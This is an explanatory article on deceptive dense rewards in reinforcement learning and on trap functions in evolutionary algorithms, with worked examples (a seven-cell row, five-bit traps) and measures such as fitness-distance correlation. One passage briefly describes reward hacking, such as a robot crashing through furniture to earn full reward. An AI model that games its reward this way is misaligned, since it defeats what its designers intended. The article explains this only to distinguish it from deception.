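# Deceptive dense rewards: how informative-looking rewards trap learners in local optima

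## What a dense reward is and how it can mislead

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most of a numerical reward. The reward may arrive only when the program completes its task, or it may grade nearly every attempt along the way. Graded rewards usually speed up learning, but researchers call some of them deceptive, meaning that each small gain in score takes the program further from the highest-scoring behaviour and it ends up with a mediocre one. The problem is just as familiar in evolutionary computation, where an algorithm breeds candidate solutions and selects among them by a score called fitness. That field produced the first formal definitions of deception in the late 1980s.

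### How an agent learns from reward

The learning program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At every step the agent observes the environment's state (a robot's position, say), picks an action by a rule known as its policy, and receives a reward. One run from a starting state to an end is an episode. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the total reward of an episode with later rewards discounted:

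G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0, only the next reward matters. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the shorter route is worth more.

Q-learning, the best-known method for learning values, estimates the return from taking each action in each state and then acting as well as possible. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, in small steps in the direction that increases the expected return.

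A learner that always took the action it rates highest would never find out whether another was better. The most common remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration. The agent takes its preferred action with probability 1 − ε and picks at random among all A actions with probability ε, so it takes each other action with probability ε/A. This is a form of dithering exploration, in which the agent makes each random choice independently, without planning how to reach new states.

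### Why designers add graded feedback

A sparse reward is the same almost everywhere and differs only when the agent achieves the task, or some rare part of it. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Keeping Your Distance* that such rewards are easy to write down, because the designer only has to state the criterion for success. They are hard to learn from, because the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another until it has succeeded once by luck. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) rewarded a simulated robot arm only for putting an object on the right shelf, and left all nine of its joints free to move. A leading policy-gradient algorithm of the time trained on this task for a billion frames without receiving a single reward.

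Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, calculate how slow learning can get in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Their agent learns by policy gradient to end its movement on a target, and the reward fades quickly outside a small radius. If the agent starts close to the target, learning time grows only with the logarithm of the initial error. Further away, it grows roughly as e^(E/2)/E, where E is the squared distance in units of the target's effective size. By that formula, an agent that starts six units away needs roughly 10,000 times as long as one that starts four units away. Withholding the reward until the end of a sequence of moves slowed learning far less. Learning was slow mainly because so few behaviours earned any reward, although large variation in conditions between episodes reduced the slowdown from exponential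 to polynomial.

Language-model agents face the same difficulty. In a common training method, the model attempts a task several times and learns from the differences in reward within that group of attempts. *Tev* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, calculates that when an agent succeeds on 5% of its attempts, 44% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success. If only success is rewarded, the model learns nothing from those groups.

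A dense reward is appealing because it gives graded feedback on most attempts or steps, such as the distance still to go, points for subgoals, or the share of a workflow completed. Sometimes it only speeds up learning. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to turn a crystal to a target orientation. Grading each move for direction and size made training faster, but an agent with a flat penalty per step and a final bonus eventually performed just as well. Dense rewards also vary in quality. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) compared two reward functions that each gave every state its own reward, and Q-learning did much worse on the one that left almost no difference in value between the best action and the next best. The better function kept all intermediate rewards negative so that no intermediate state could become more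 attractive than the goal.

### When a reward is deceptive

A reward is deceptive when improving it locally leads a learner away from the behaviour that earns the most. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) informally defines a problem as deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm would not reach the objective in a reasonable amount of time. The paper's example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. To get free, you first have to push your fingers further in, although pulling them out seems the obvious solution. A score based on how far the fingers had come out would fall with this necessary first move. The pushed-in position is a stepping stone, an intermediate solution that leads to a better one whether or not it scores well itself.

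*Superstition in the Network* (2019) defines a deceptive game as one whose reward structure leads the learner away from an optimal policy, for instance because an action that gives an early reward ends exploration too soon.

Lehman and Stanley's definition is broad enough to include searches that fail because the score gives them nothing to follow, which is a different fault from a score that is, in their phrase, "actively pointing the wrong way". Ecoffet and colleagues separate the cases with the example of a household robot on its way to a coffee machine. If the robot earns a reward only on arrival, the reward is flat, because every route that falls short earns the same. If it earns more the closer it gets in a straight line, the reward is deceptive, because the robot may drive into a dead end when the route that works first leads away from the machine. The robot may also earn full reward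 by knocking over furniture or driving through a wall to reach the machine. This is reward hacking, where the highest-scoring behaviour is itself wrong.

One way to tell these apart is to ask whether the designer would object to the highest-scoring policy. If so, the reward is open to hacking. If not, the problem lies on the path to that policy, and the behaviours close to the agent's current one show what it is. If they all score the same, the reward is flat. If they all score worse, the agent is at a local optimum, where no small change improves its score although some distant behaviour would score higher. The distinction matters because a more powerful search can get an agent off a local optimum but tends to make hacking worse, since it finds the unwanted maximum sooner.

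In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, an article from 1960, Minsky discussed machines that improve by small steps uphill and granted that a false peak would trap them. But he thought that for really difficult problems, the deeper trouble was usually finding any significant peak at all, because most of the ground consisted of level "mesas" on which small steps bring no information. A dense reward adds a slope to this level ground, but the slope may lead away from the goal.

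In practice, reward hacking and deception can be hard to separate. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) studied rewards from vision-language models, networks that match images to text, which sometimes reward an agent for an instruction it has not carried out. These false rewards kept agents at local optima near their starting point, even with an added exploration bonus. The paper calls this hacking, but deception is the better term where finishing the task would still have given more total reward.

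### Seven cells in a row

An example small enough to work out by hand shows the mechanism. Seven cells lie in a row, and the reward depends only on the cell where an episode ends.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The agent starts in cell 3. An episode lasts four steps, and at each step the agent may go left, stay or go right. The best policy is to go right four times and collect 10, which is also what the designer wants, so this example does not involve reward hacking.

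The agent cannot see the row, so it has to discover by trial that cell 3 gives a reward of 3, cells 2 and 4 give 2, and cells 1 and 5 give 1. Leaving cell 3 nearly always lowers its reward, so unless an early episode happens to end in cell 7, a Q-learning agent soon prefers to stay in cell 3 and to return there when it strays. After that, it can reach cell 7 only by exploring, and because it has four steps, all four must be exploratory moves to the right. With ε = 0.1 and three actions, each such move has probability 0.1/3, or 1 in 30. The chance of four in a row is (0.1/3)⁴, or one episode in 810,000. Even after 810,000 episodes, there is a 37% chance that the agent has never received the reward of 10 in cell 7. Raising that reward to ten million would not change the odds, because the agent has no estimate of a reward it has never received.

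The width of the dip between the two peaks matters a lot. In the next table, the 10 is nearer or further away, low-reward cells fill the gap, and the episode is just long enough to reach the 10.

| Steps from cell 3 to the 10 | Agent that prefers cell 3, ε = 0.1 | Agent that moves at random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 900 | 1 in 9 |
| 3 | 1 in 27,000 | 1 in 27 |
| 4 | 1 in 810,000 | 1 in 81 |
| 5 | 1 in 24.3 million | 1 in 243 |
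| 6 | 1 in 729 million | 1 in 729 |

Each extra cell makes the wait 30 times longer for an agent that has learned to prefer cell 3, but only three times longer for one that moves at random. An agent with a sparse reward would behave much like the random one here. If only cell 7 gave a reward, all the agent's estimates would stay at zero until it got there. As long as it broke ties at random, it would wander and reach the reward of 10 after 81 episodes on average. The small graded rewards don't change the best policy, but they make the agent 10,000 times less likely to discover it in a given episode.

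### The learner and the starting point

The same seven numbers are harmless to an agent that starts in cell 6. If a move against the end of the row leaves it in place, an agent moving at random from there ends in cell 7 in 26 episodes out of 81, so its estimates include the 10 almost at once. An optimum's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a given learner ends at that optimum. For a learner that only compares neighbouring cells, cells 1 to 5 belong to the basin of cell 3, and cells 6 and 7 to the basin of cell 7. Trott and colleagues describe a similar case on a curved track, where a reward for closeness to the goal has its maximum in the right place, but the agent still gets stuck because of where it starts. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* draws on earlier theory to caution that a learner is not guaranteed to eventually reach the global optimum unless episodes can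 begin in every state.

The exploration rule matters as much as the start. Raising ε to 0.3 improves the odds in the seven-cell row to one in 10,000, but it also adds random moves to every episode. A less wasteful change is to repeat each randomly chosen action for several steps. Murphy describes this variant of epsilon-greedy, which can help an agent escape local optima. If every exploratory choice lasted four steps, one episode in 30 would end in cell 7.

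In *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) prove a theorem about this dependence. They define a quantity that measures how much better some other policy is than the agent's current one, scaled down according to how rarely the agent's exploration samples what that policy would do. The number of episodes an agent may spend on poor policies grows with the inverse square of this quantity, so the bound depends jointly on the reward and the exploration rule. They illustrate this with three versions of a grid world that have the same layout and best policy, with the goal 13 steps from the start. When only the goal gives a reward, epsilon-greedy can need a number of episodes exponential in 13. With small rewards every few steps along the shortest path, the exponent falls to the spacing between them, since the agent never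 has to change more than that many actions to get more reward. When the small rewards lead into a far corner instead, the agent follows them and the exponent returns to 13. The seven-cell row has the same structure, with an exponent of 4.

Agents that plan ahead also differ in which games deceive them. In *Deceptive Games*, Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) ran 36 game-playing programs on small arcade games in which the tempting choice leads to a lower score than the best one. No program solved all of them. In one game, the top-ranked program overall took the better course in 2 of 10 runs, while a simple greedy search, ranked 33rd, did so in 9. Anderson and colleagues conclude that a game's difficulty can, at least in part, be defined only relative to a particular program. They also observe that an agent with unlimited computation could not be deceived, because it could try every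 sequence of moves. The seven-cell row has only 81 possible sequences of four moves, so an agent that tried each once would have found the 10 by its 81st episode.

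## Trap functions: bit-string problems whose partial clues point the wrong way

The best reward in the seven-cell row lies behind a dip, but a learner could still find it by trying all 81 sequences of moves. Trap functions put the same kind of dip into the scores of bit strings, where each added bit doubles the number of candidates and exhaustive search soon becomes impractical. Researchers in evolutionary computation use them as a worst case for their algorithms. A trap function gives every string a graded score and is simple enough that theorists can often prove how long an algorithm will take to solve it.

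### How an evolutionary algorithm searches

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random candidates, in this case strings of zeros and ones, and computes the fitness of each. It picks parents, favouring fitter strings (selection). It combines pairs of parents (crossover), for instance by joining the first two bits of 11010 to the last three of 00111 to make 11111. It then flips a few bits at random (mutation), usually flipping each of a string's n bits with probability 1/n, so one bit changes on average. The new strings replace some or all of the old ones, and the cycle repeats. Researchers usually call an evolutionary algorithm with crossover a genetic algorithm.

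The simplest variant, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, mutates one parent to produce one offspring and keeps the offspring if it scores at least as well as the parent. It behaves much like a hill climber, except that it occasionally flips several bits at once. It can escape a trap's local optimum only through these rare large steps.

### Schemata and building blocks

Selection acts on whole strings, but it also changes how common each fragment is. A schema is a template for such fragments, with # wherever either value will do, so #11 matches 011 and 111. Its order is the number of positions it fixes, and its fitness is the average fitness of all strings that match it. *Polynomials, Basis Sets, and Deceptiveness in Genetic Algorithms* (Liepins and Vose, 1991) starts from the schema theorem, under which a schema with above-average fitness should gain copies in the next generation unless crossover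 breaks it up.

*An Investigation of Messy Genetic Algorithms* (Goldberg, Deb and Korb, 1990) uses the term "building blocks" for short, highly fit combinations of bits. A genetic algorithm is meant to find good small blocks and join them into larger ones. Yang's *Constructing Dynamic Test Environments for Genetic Algorithms Based on Problem Difficulty* traces this idea to John Holland.

In 1987, David Goldberg gave the name deception to the case where this hope fails because low-order schemata with high averages lead away from the best string. Goldberg's minimal deceptive problem needs only two bits. Suppose that 11 scores 10, 01 scores 8, 00 scores 7 and 10 scores 0. The best string starts with 1, but strings that start with 1 average 5 and strings that start with 0 average 7.5. The second bit gives a correct clue, since strings that end in 1 average 9 and the others 3.5. Both bits cannot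 mislead at once. That would require

f(00) + f(01) > f(10) + f(11) and f(00) + f(10) > f(01) + f(11),

and adding the two lines gives f(00) > f(11), so 11 would not be the best string.

Misleading averages do not guarantee failure. The best string, 11, scores above the population's average until it has taken over, so selection alone would multiply it. But it can be lost, because crossover with 00 produces 10 and 01. Goldberg's *Genetic Algorithms and Walsh Functions* later added the expected disruption of schemata by different operators to the analysis.

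Problems with longer strings can be more thoroughly deceptive. Liepins and Vose call a problem fully deceptive if, for every set of positions short of the whole string, the schema that matches the opposite of the best string scores higher than all others that fix the same positions. Goldberg built the first example, with three bits, and Liepins and Vose constructed one for every length above two. They also found that the deception depends on the encoding, because a linear recoding of the bits makes their functions fully easy, meaning that the schema matching the best string wins every such comparison. After the recoding, the two highest-scoring strings differ in only one bit instead of in every bit.

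### The five-bit trap

The standard trap depends only on the number of ones. A string of k bits with u ones scores

k if u = k, and k − 1 − u otherwise.

With k = 5, strings with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 ones score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and 11111 scores 5. From any string except 11111, changing a one to a zero raises the score by 1 and leads towards 00000, where every bit is wrong.

The average scores also favour 0. Of the 16 strings that begin with 0, one scores 4, four score 3, six score 2, four score 1 and one scores 0, for an average of 2.0. Of the 16 that begin with 1, one scores 5, one scores 3, four score 2, six score 1 and four score 0, for an average of 1.375. Selection on single bits therefore favours 0 at every position, and selection on larger fragments does not correct the mistake.

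| Bits fixed | Average if all are 0 | Average if all are 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.375 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |

Fragments that mix zeros and ones also have lower average scores than all-zero fragments, so the five-bit trap is fully deceptive. A climber that flips one random bit at a time, and keeps the change if the score rises, reaches 11111 from 1 in 16 random starts. It must either start there or start with four ones and flip the remaining zero first.

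The false peak must be fairly high for the trap to work. Yang describes a general trap with adjustable peaks and quotes Kalyanmoy Deb and Goldberg's condition for deception. For five bits with the slope turning at four ones, the false peak must be at least 57% as high as the true one, and here it is 80%. If 00000 scored only 2 and the slope below it were half as steep, strings with a 0 in any given position would still score higher on average than those with a 1, by 1.0 to 0.84. But fixing four bits at 1 would give an average of 2.5, against 1.75 for fixing them at 0. A genetic algorithm that managed to assemble four ones would then be led towards the true peak.

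Very short traps are not deceptive in Goldberg's sense. With k = 2, strings that begin with 1 average 1.0 and strings that begin with 0 average 0.5. The two averages tie at k = 3, and from k = 4 onwards strings that begin with 0 have the higher average. But even the two-bit trap has a local optimum at 00, which scores 1, because flipping either bit lowers the score to 0. An algorithm that moves one bit at a time gets stuck there, while one that compares averages over many strings need not.

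### Why mutation alone takes so long

A longer problem consists of m separate blocks of k bits, each scored as a trap, with the scores added up. Every block has a peak at all zeros and a higher one at all ones. No single flip improves a string whose blocks are all at one of these peaks. There are 2^m such strings, and all except the string of all ones are false optima. With ten five-bit blocks, there are 1,023 false optima. One of them, the string of 50 zeros, scores 40 out of 50, so someone who did not know the maximum could easily mistake it for a success.

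Other block designs are even harder to solve. *Multimodal Deceptive Functions* (Deb, Horn and Goldberg, 1993) gave each block two best strings, all zeros and all ones, and put the false peaks halfway between them, at the strings with equal numbers of zeros and ones. A six-bit block then has 20 false peaks. Five such blocks have more than five million combinations of peaks, of which only 32 are best.

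Qiao (2024), in *Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm (GOMEA)*, divides a run of the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm on concatenated traps into two stages. In the first, each block reaches its nearest peak, which takes at most about n ln n steps for a string of n bits. In the second, a block stuck at all zeros can improve only if all k of its bits flip in the same mutation. If only four bits of a five-bit block flip, its score drops from 4 to 0, and the algorithm will almost always reject the change. The chance that a mutation flips all of one particular block and leaves the rest of the string unchanged is about 1/(e·n^k), or one in 780 million for ten five-bit blocks. Qiao's upper bound for solving all m blocks is of order n^k · ln m.

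A Jump function has a single gap of adjustable width g. The score rises with the number of ones until g zeros are left, falls with each additional one, and then jumps to its maximum when the string is all ones. Doerr and Lutzeyer (2024), in *Hyper-Heuristics Can Profit From Global Variation Operators*, report that the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm needs time of order n^g for every gap width, again because it has to flip the last g zeros together. When g = n, there is no rising slope and the whole string is one trap, so the time is of order n^n, while blind guessing would need about 2^n tries. For a string of 20 bits, that means roughly 10^26 mutations compared with about a million guesses. The penalty for following the score is far larger here than in the seven-cell row.

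Standard mutation rarely crosses such gaps because it flips one bit on average and hardly ever five. If it flipped each of 50 bits with probability 5/50 instead of 1/50, the chance of flipping exactly the right five would rise from 1 in 780 million to 1 in 11 million. Nobody knows the gap's width, g, in advance, so heavy-tailed mutation draws a new rate each time from a distribution in which large values are fairly common. According to Doerr and Lutzeyer, this speeds up the search on Jump functions by a factor that grows like g raised to a multiple of g, but the exponent of n in the search time stays at g.

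Crossover can lower the exponent in the escape time. *Asymptotical Analysis of the (1 + (λ, λ)) GA Escape Time* (Eremeev and Topchii, 2026) studies a genetic algorithm that makes several offspring by flipping the same large number of bits in each. An offspring in which all g remaining zeros flipped has more ones than its siblings, and it scores higher as long as enough other bits flipped to keep it out of the dip. The algorithm then crosses this offspring with the parent, taking most bits from the parent, which undoes the harmful flips. The escape takes at most about (n/g)^(g/2) evaluations, apart from a factor exponential in g.

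Accepting worse strings is another way to cross a dip, but how well it works depends on which way the dip slopes. On Cliff functions, the score drops once, then rises towards the best string. A method that occasionally accepts any one-bit change, however bad, solves them in O(n³) steps. On Jump functions, the slope inside the gap leads the search back to where it came from. Doerr and Lutzeyer prove that the same method then needs at least n^(2g−1)/(2g−1)! steps, up to a constant factor, for gap sizes g up to about the square root of n. This is much slower than the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm. When they replaced the method's one-bit flips with standard mutation, it became at least as fast as that algorithm.

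### DeceptiveLeadingBlocks and the dispute over populations

*On the Limitations of the Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm to Deception* (Lehre and Nguyen, 2019) introduces a milder test called DeceptiveLeadingBlocks. It divides the string into pairs and gives 2 points for each 11 in an unbroken run from the left. The first pair that is not 11 earns 1 point if it is 00 and nothing if it is 01 or 10, and later pairs do not count. So 11 11 00 01 scores 5, 11 11 01 01 scores 4, and 11 11 11 01 scores 6.

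An algorithm may therefore meet n/2 two-bit traps, one after another. It takes at most about e·n² mutations to flip both bits of a pair without flipping any bit that matters to its left, so the total is O(n³). Lehre and Nguyen prove bounds of this order for several simple evolutionary algorithms, if their populations are not too large. Doerr and Krejca (2020), in *The Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm Copes Well With Deception and Epistasis*, calculate that the (1+1) version needs about (e − 1)/4 · n³ evaluations, or about 430,000 for 100 bits.

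The univariate marginal distribution algorithm (UMDA) stores the probability of a 1 at each position. In each round it draws λ strings from these probabilities, selects the best μ, and sets each probability to the share of ones among them. Lehre and Nguyen prove that its expected runtime on DeceptiveLeadingBlocks grows exponentially with μ unless selection is extremely strict. They conclude that methods that treat bits as independent have inherent limits on deceptive problems.

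Doerr and Krejca reject that conclusion and blame populations that are too small. A pair does not affect selection until the pairs before it are nearly all solved. Until then its two probabilities drift at random, and in a small population they can drift so close to zero that the algorithm almost never draws 11 once the pair starts to affect selection. If μ is at least of order n log n, the probabilities stay near one half. About a quarter of the relevant strings then have 11 in the critical pair, which is enough to fill all μ places, so one round usually settles the pair. With probability at least 1 − 9/n, a UMDA with a suitable population size finishes in O(n² log n) evaluations, faster than the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm.

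The reply is convincing for this problem but does not apply to longer traps. In a two-bit trap, the average for single bits favours 1, so a population large enough to measure it well provides a correct clue. In a five-bit trap, the average favours 0, so a larger population would only make the UMDA follow the wrong clue more reliably. Lehre and Nguyen cite earlier work in which the UMDA drove its probabilities to the lower limit on concatenated five-bit traps and got stuck.

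The two-bit dip is also shallow enough to cross by accepting a temporary loss. The Metropolis algorithm accepts a worse string with a probability that falls as the loss grows. In *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory*, Wang, Zheng and Doerr (2021) prove that, with a suitable setting, it solves DeceptiveLeadingBlocks in O(n²) evaluations. They also prove that order n³ is the best possible for any algorithm that keeps a single string, never accepts a loss, and treats all positions and both bit values alike.

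### Lamarckian and Baldwinian search

Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr (2026), in *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect*, extended DeceptiveLeadingBlocks from pairs to blocks of k bits and added a local search to the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm. Starting from each offspring string, the local search repeatedly flips whichever single bit raises the score most, until no flip raises it. In the Lamarckian version, the improved string replaces the offspring. In the Baldwinian version, the offspring is unchanged, but its fitness is the score that local search would reach from it. The Darwinian version is the ordinary algorithm, without local search.

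| Version | How it leaves a false peak | Order of iterations | Order of evaluations if each local-search step costs n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | All k bits flip at once | n^(k+1) | n^(k+1) |
| Lamarckian | k − 1 bits flip at once, and local search flips the last | n^k | at most n^(k+1) |
| Baldwinian | Bits flip one at a time | n² | n⁴ |

The Baldwinian version does so well because its fitness has no dip. Take a five-bit block at 00000. If one bit flips, local search would lead back to 00000, so the mutant has the same Baldwinian fitness as its parent and the algorithm accepts it. The same holds for two or three ones, so the block can drift among these strings without losing fitness. Once it has four ones, local search would finish at 11111, so its fitness jumps and the algorithm never accepts a return to 00000.

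Measured in evaluations, under the pessimistic assumption in the last column, the Baldwinian version is the slowest for k = 2, level with the others for k = 3 and the fastest from k = 4. Benito and colleagues also compared population-based versions on two graph problems, with six datasets for each. The Darwinian version had the lowest average score on every dataset, although the comparison did not count the work done by the local search.

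### Learning which bits belong together

All the algorithms so far handle bits separately or cut strings without regard to the blocks. An algorithm that could exchange whole blocks would only need to find 11111 by chance in one string and copy it into the others, so it would never have to cross the dip. The relationship between bits that belong to the same block is called linkage.

Qiao analyses GOMEA, an algorithm that copies whole blocks between strings, assuming it is told which bits form each block. A random five-bit block is 11111 with probability 1/32, so for ten blocks a population of 320 random strings contains about ten correct copies of each. The algorithm takes a string, replaces one block with the same block from a random donor, and keeps the change only if the total score rises. Since 11111 scores 5 and every other block at most 4, a correct block always replaces an incorrect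 one and is never replaced itself. The correct blocks spread through the population until one string has them all. For m blocks of k bits, the bound is of order m³·2^k, provided that the number of blocks grows faster than their length. For ten five-bit blocks, which make a string of n = 50 bits, m³·2^k is 32,000 and n^k is 312 million, ignoring constant factors.

An algorithm with the wrong linkage can be misled again. For example, it might treat two three-bit traps as one six-bit block. The string 111 011 scores 3 + 0 and a donor's 000 000 scores 2 + 2, so the algorithm accepts the exchange and loses the correct block 111. Crossover that ignores the blocks does similar damage. In Qiao's experiments on six four-bit traps, a genetic algorithm that mixed its parents bit by bit solved the problem in only about half of its runs, even with ten times GOMEA's time limit.

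In practice an algorithm has to learn which bits form each block. Goldberg and colleagues did this with a "messy" genetic algorithm. It labels each bit with its position, so strings can be incomplete and bits that belong together can sit side by side. The algorithm starts with every possible fragment of a chosen length and scores each one by filling in the missing bits from a locally optimal string. A fragment then improves the score only if it is a real building block. Selection multiplies the good fragments, and the algorithm splices them together. In March 1989 it solved a 30-bit problem made of three-bit deceptive functions without being given the grouping of the bits. They reported that no genetic algorithm had previously solved a provably difficult problem without such information. The method required 32,480 fragments in this case, and the number grows roughly as n^k for n-bit strings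 and fragments of length k.

Later methods infer the linkage from the population. *A Multifactorial Optimization Paradigm for Linkage Tree Genetic Algorithm* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2020) describes one that measures how strongly positions depend on each other among selected strings. It merges the most strongly dependent positions into clusters, then keeps merging clusters until it has a tree. Crossover swaps one cluster at a time and keeps the result if it is better. The blocks in a trap function are easy to detect this way because, after some hill climbing, nearly every block is all zeros or all ones, so bits in the same block agree and bits in different blocks are unrelated.

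The slope that leads each block to 00000 therefore also shows which bits form the block. But the population must still contain the correct version of every block by chance, and the number of strings this requires grows as 2^k for blocks of k bits. That number is manageable for five-bit blocks. When a single trap covers the whole string, there are no smaller blocks to learn, so linkage learning does no better than guessing.

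## Measuring how misleading a score is

Theorists design trap functions to mislead, so they already know that these scores are deceptive. For an unfamiliar score, researchers have looked for a number that would show whether it misleads without a full search. The measures that detect deception best can only be calculated if the solution is already known. The others do not distinguish a slope towards the goal from a slope away from it.

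### Correlating score with distance

Jones and Forrest, in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, proposed the best-known measure in 1995. It takes a sample of candidates and records each one's score f and its distance d from the best solution. For bit strings, the distance is usually the number of bits that differ. The fitness-distance correlation (FDC) is

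FDC = C / (σ_f · σ_d),

where C is the covariance of score and distance and the σs are their standard deviations. A perfect guide to a maximum gives −1, because the score rises steadily as the distance shrinks.

The five-bit trap has only 32 strings, so the sample can include all of them.

| Ones | Strings | Distance from 11111 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
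| 3 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The average score is 1.6875, the average distance is 2.5, and the average of score times distance is 5. The covariance is therefore 5 − 1.6875 × 2.5 = 0.78. Dividing by the standard deviations, 1.18 and 1.12, gives a correlation of +0.59. Without 11111, the correlation would be exactly +1, since every other string scores one less than its distance. In a ten-bit trap, where the best string is one of 1,024 strings, the correlation is +0.98.

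*Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis* (Altenberg, 1997) gives Jones and Forrest's thresholds as ±0.15. A problem is misleading if the correlation is +0.15 or above and straightforward if it is −0.15 or below. Between those values the correlation is inconclusive, and the researcher has to look at a scatter plot of score against distance. For example, Liepins and Vose's recoding of the bits can give a correlation of zero because half the strings lie on a rising line and half on a falling one, forming an X on the plot. Jones and Forrest reported that the measure correctly classified some deceptive problems as easy and some non-deceptive ones as difficult.

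If there is one best string and the sample includes every string, the covariance between score and distance from the best string depends only on the average effect of each bit. For each position, take the average score with the wrong bit minus the average score with the right bit. The covariance is the sum of these differences divided by four. In the five-bit trap the two averages are 2.0 and 1.375 at every position, so the covariance is 5 × 0.625 / 4 = 0.78. Information that appears only in combinations of two or more bits does not affect it. The correlation also stays the same as blocks are added. Ten separate five-bit traps give the same +0.59 as one, although a single trap can be solved by trying all 32 strings.

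### Where the correlation fails

Altenberg's counterexample is based on how many times a string switches between 0 and 1, which is once for 0011 and three times for 0101. Fitness falls as switches increase, with an adjustment that removes any visible link between fitness and distance from the best string, all ones. Swapping every 0 and 1 leaves the number of switches unchanged, so neither bit value has a higher average fitness, and the correlation between fitness and distance is practically zero. The scatter plot shows no useful pattern either, so the problem counts as difficult under Jones and Forrest's rules.

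A genetic algorithm with crossover and no mutation solved the function fairly easily. It found the best 24-bit string in all of 200 runs and the best 50-bit string in 41% of them. The successful 50-bit runs needed about a million evaluations, roughly a billionth of all possible strings. With mutation and no crossover, the algorithm settled on strings made of one run of zeros and one equally long run of ones, and never found the best string. Because the function is easy for crossover and nearly hopeless for mutation, no measure based only on scores and differing bits can correctly predict its difficulty for both. When Altenberg measured distance by the number of crossovers needed to reach the best string, the correlation between score and distance became clearly negative, which correctly predicted that crossover would succeed.

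Altenberg left open whether the measure could also fail when the correlation is large. The seven-cell row suggests that it can, at least outside the genetic algorithms for which Jones and Forrest intended it. With distance counted in cells, the row's correlation is −0.48, well inside the "straightforward" range, yet an agent that prefers cell 3 needs 810,000 episodes on average to reach the 10 in cell 7. The correlation is negative only because of that 10. Without cell 7 it is +0.46, which much better describes the experience of an agent that has never been there.

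*Fitness landscape of the cellular automata majority problem* (2007) raises the more practical objection that FDC does not predict anything, because it requires knowledge of the optima. The paper still uses FDC to judge how easily a search could reach optima that earlier work had found. That use is reasonable, but it doesn't help a designer who hasn't yet seen a good solution.

### Ruggedness and interaction between bits

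Ruggedness can be measured without knowing the best solution. A common method is to take a random walk through the candidates, changing one bit at a time, and correlate each score with the next. A correlation near 1 means that neighbouring candidates have similar scores. A low correlation means that scores often change sharply between neighbours, so a search that takes small steps is likely to meet many local optima.

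A score can change smoothly between neighbouring strings and still lead a learner away from the best one. If the score of a 20-bit string is its number of ones, neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.90. The correlation is also 0.90 for a single 20-bit trap, because a random walk almost never reaches the one string that breaks the trap's otherwise steady trend.

Altenberg discusses two related measures that use the algorithm's own operators instead of single-bit changes. Parent-offspring correlation compares the fitness of parents and their offspring, and would have correctly classified the switch-counting function as easy. Evolvability is the probability that offspring are fitter than their parents. It predicted that crossover would succeed and that mutation would stop just short of the best string, but measuring it took as much computation as running the algorithm. Evolvability can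 also be high all along a path that is far too long to follow.

Other measures detect epistasis, where the effect of one bit depends on the values of others. A Walsh decomposition writes the score as an average plus contributions from single bits, pairs, triples and so on. In Goldberg's two-bit problem, where 11 scores 10, 01 scores 8, 00 scores 7 and 10 scores 0, the average is 6.25. A 1 in the first position contributes −1.25 and a 0 contributes +1.25. In the second position, a 1 contributes +2.75 and a 0 contributes −2.75. The pair contributes +2.25 if the bits agree and −2.25 if they differ. The score of 11 is 6.25 − 1.25 + 2.75 + 2.25 = 10.

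*Novel Metric based on Walsh Coefficients* tested a measure of this kind on estimation-of-distribution algorithms, the family that includes the UMDA. *Novel Metric based on Walsh Coefficients for measuring problem difficulty* (2022) found that it tracked the number of evaluations a problem required better than measures based on entropy did. But the amount of interaction says little about deception. In the five-bit trap, single bits account for 35% of the variance in scores and interactions for the rest. Reversing the sign of the single-bit contributions, and changing nothing else, gives strings with zero to five ones these scores:

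0.875, 1.125, 1.375, 1.625, 1.875, 8.125.

The interactions are as strong as before, but now each added 1 raises the score, so any hill climber reaches 11111. The signs of the interactions do differ between the two cases. However, Forrest and Mitchell (1993) point out in *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?* that computing the signs exactly requires scoring every string, which already identifies the best one. They recommend running the algorithm instead.

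### Does deception explain difficulty?

These measures compete with an older idea, that deception itself makes a problem hard, which Das and Whitley (1991) claimed in *The Only Challenging Problems Are Deceptive*. In Whitley's definition, a problem contains deception if the best-scoring schema for some set of positions disagrees with the best-scoring schema once further positions are fixed. Without such disagreement, the value with the higher average score at each single position must belong to the best string, so a search could find that string by comparing two averages per position.

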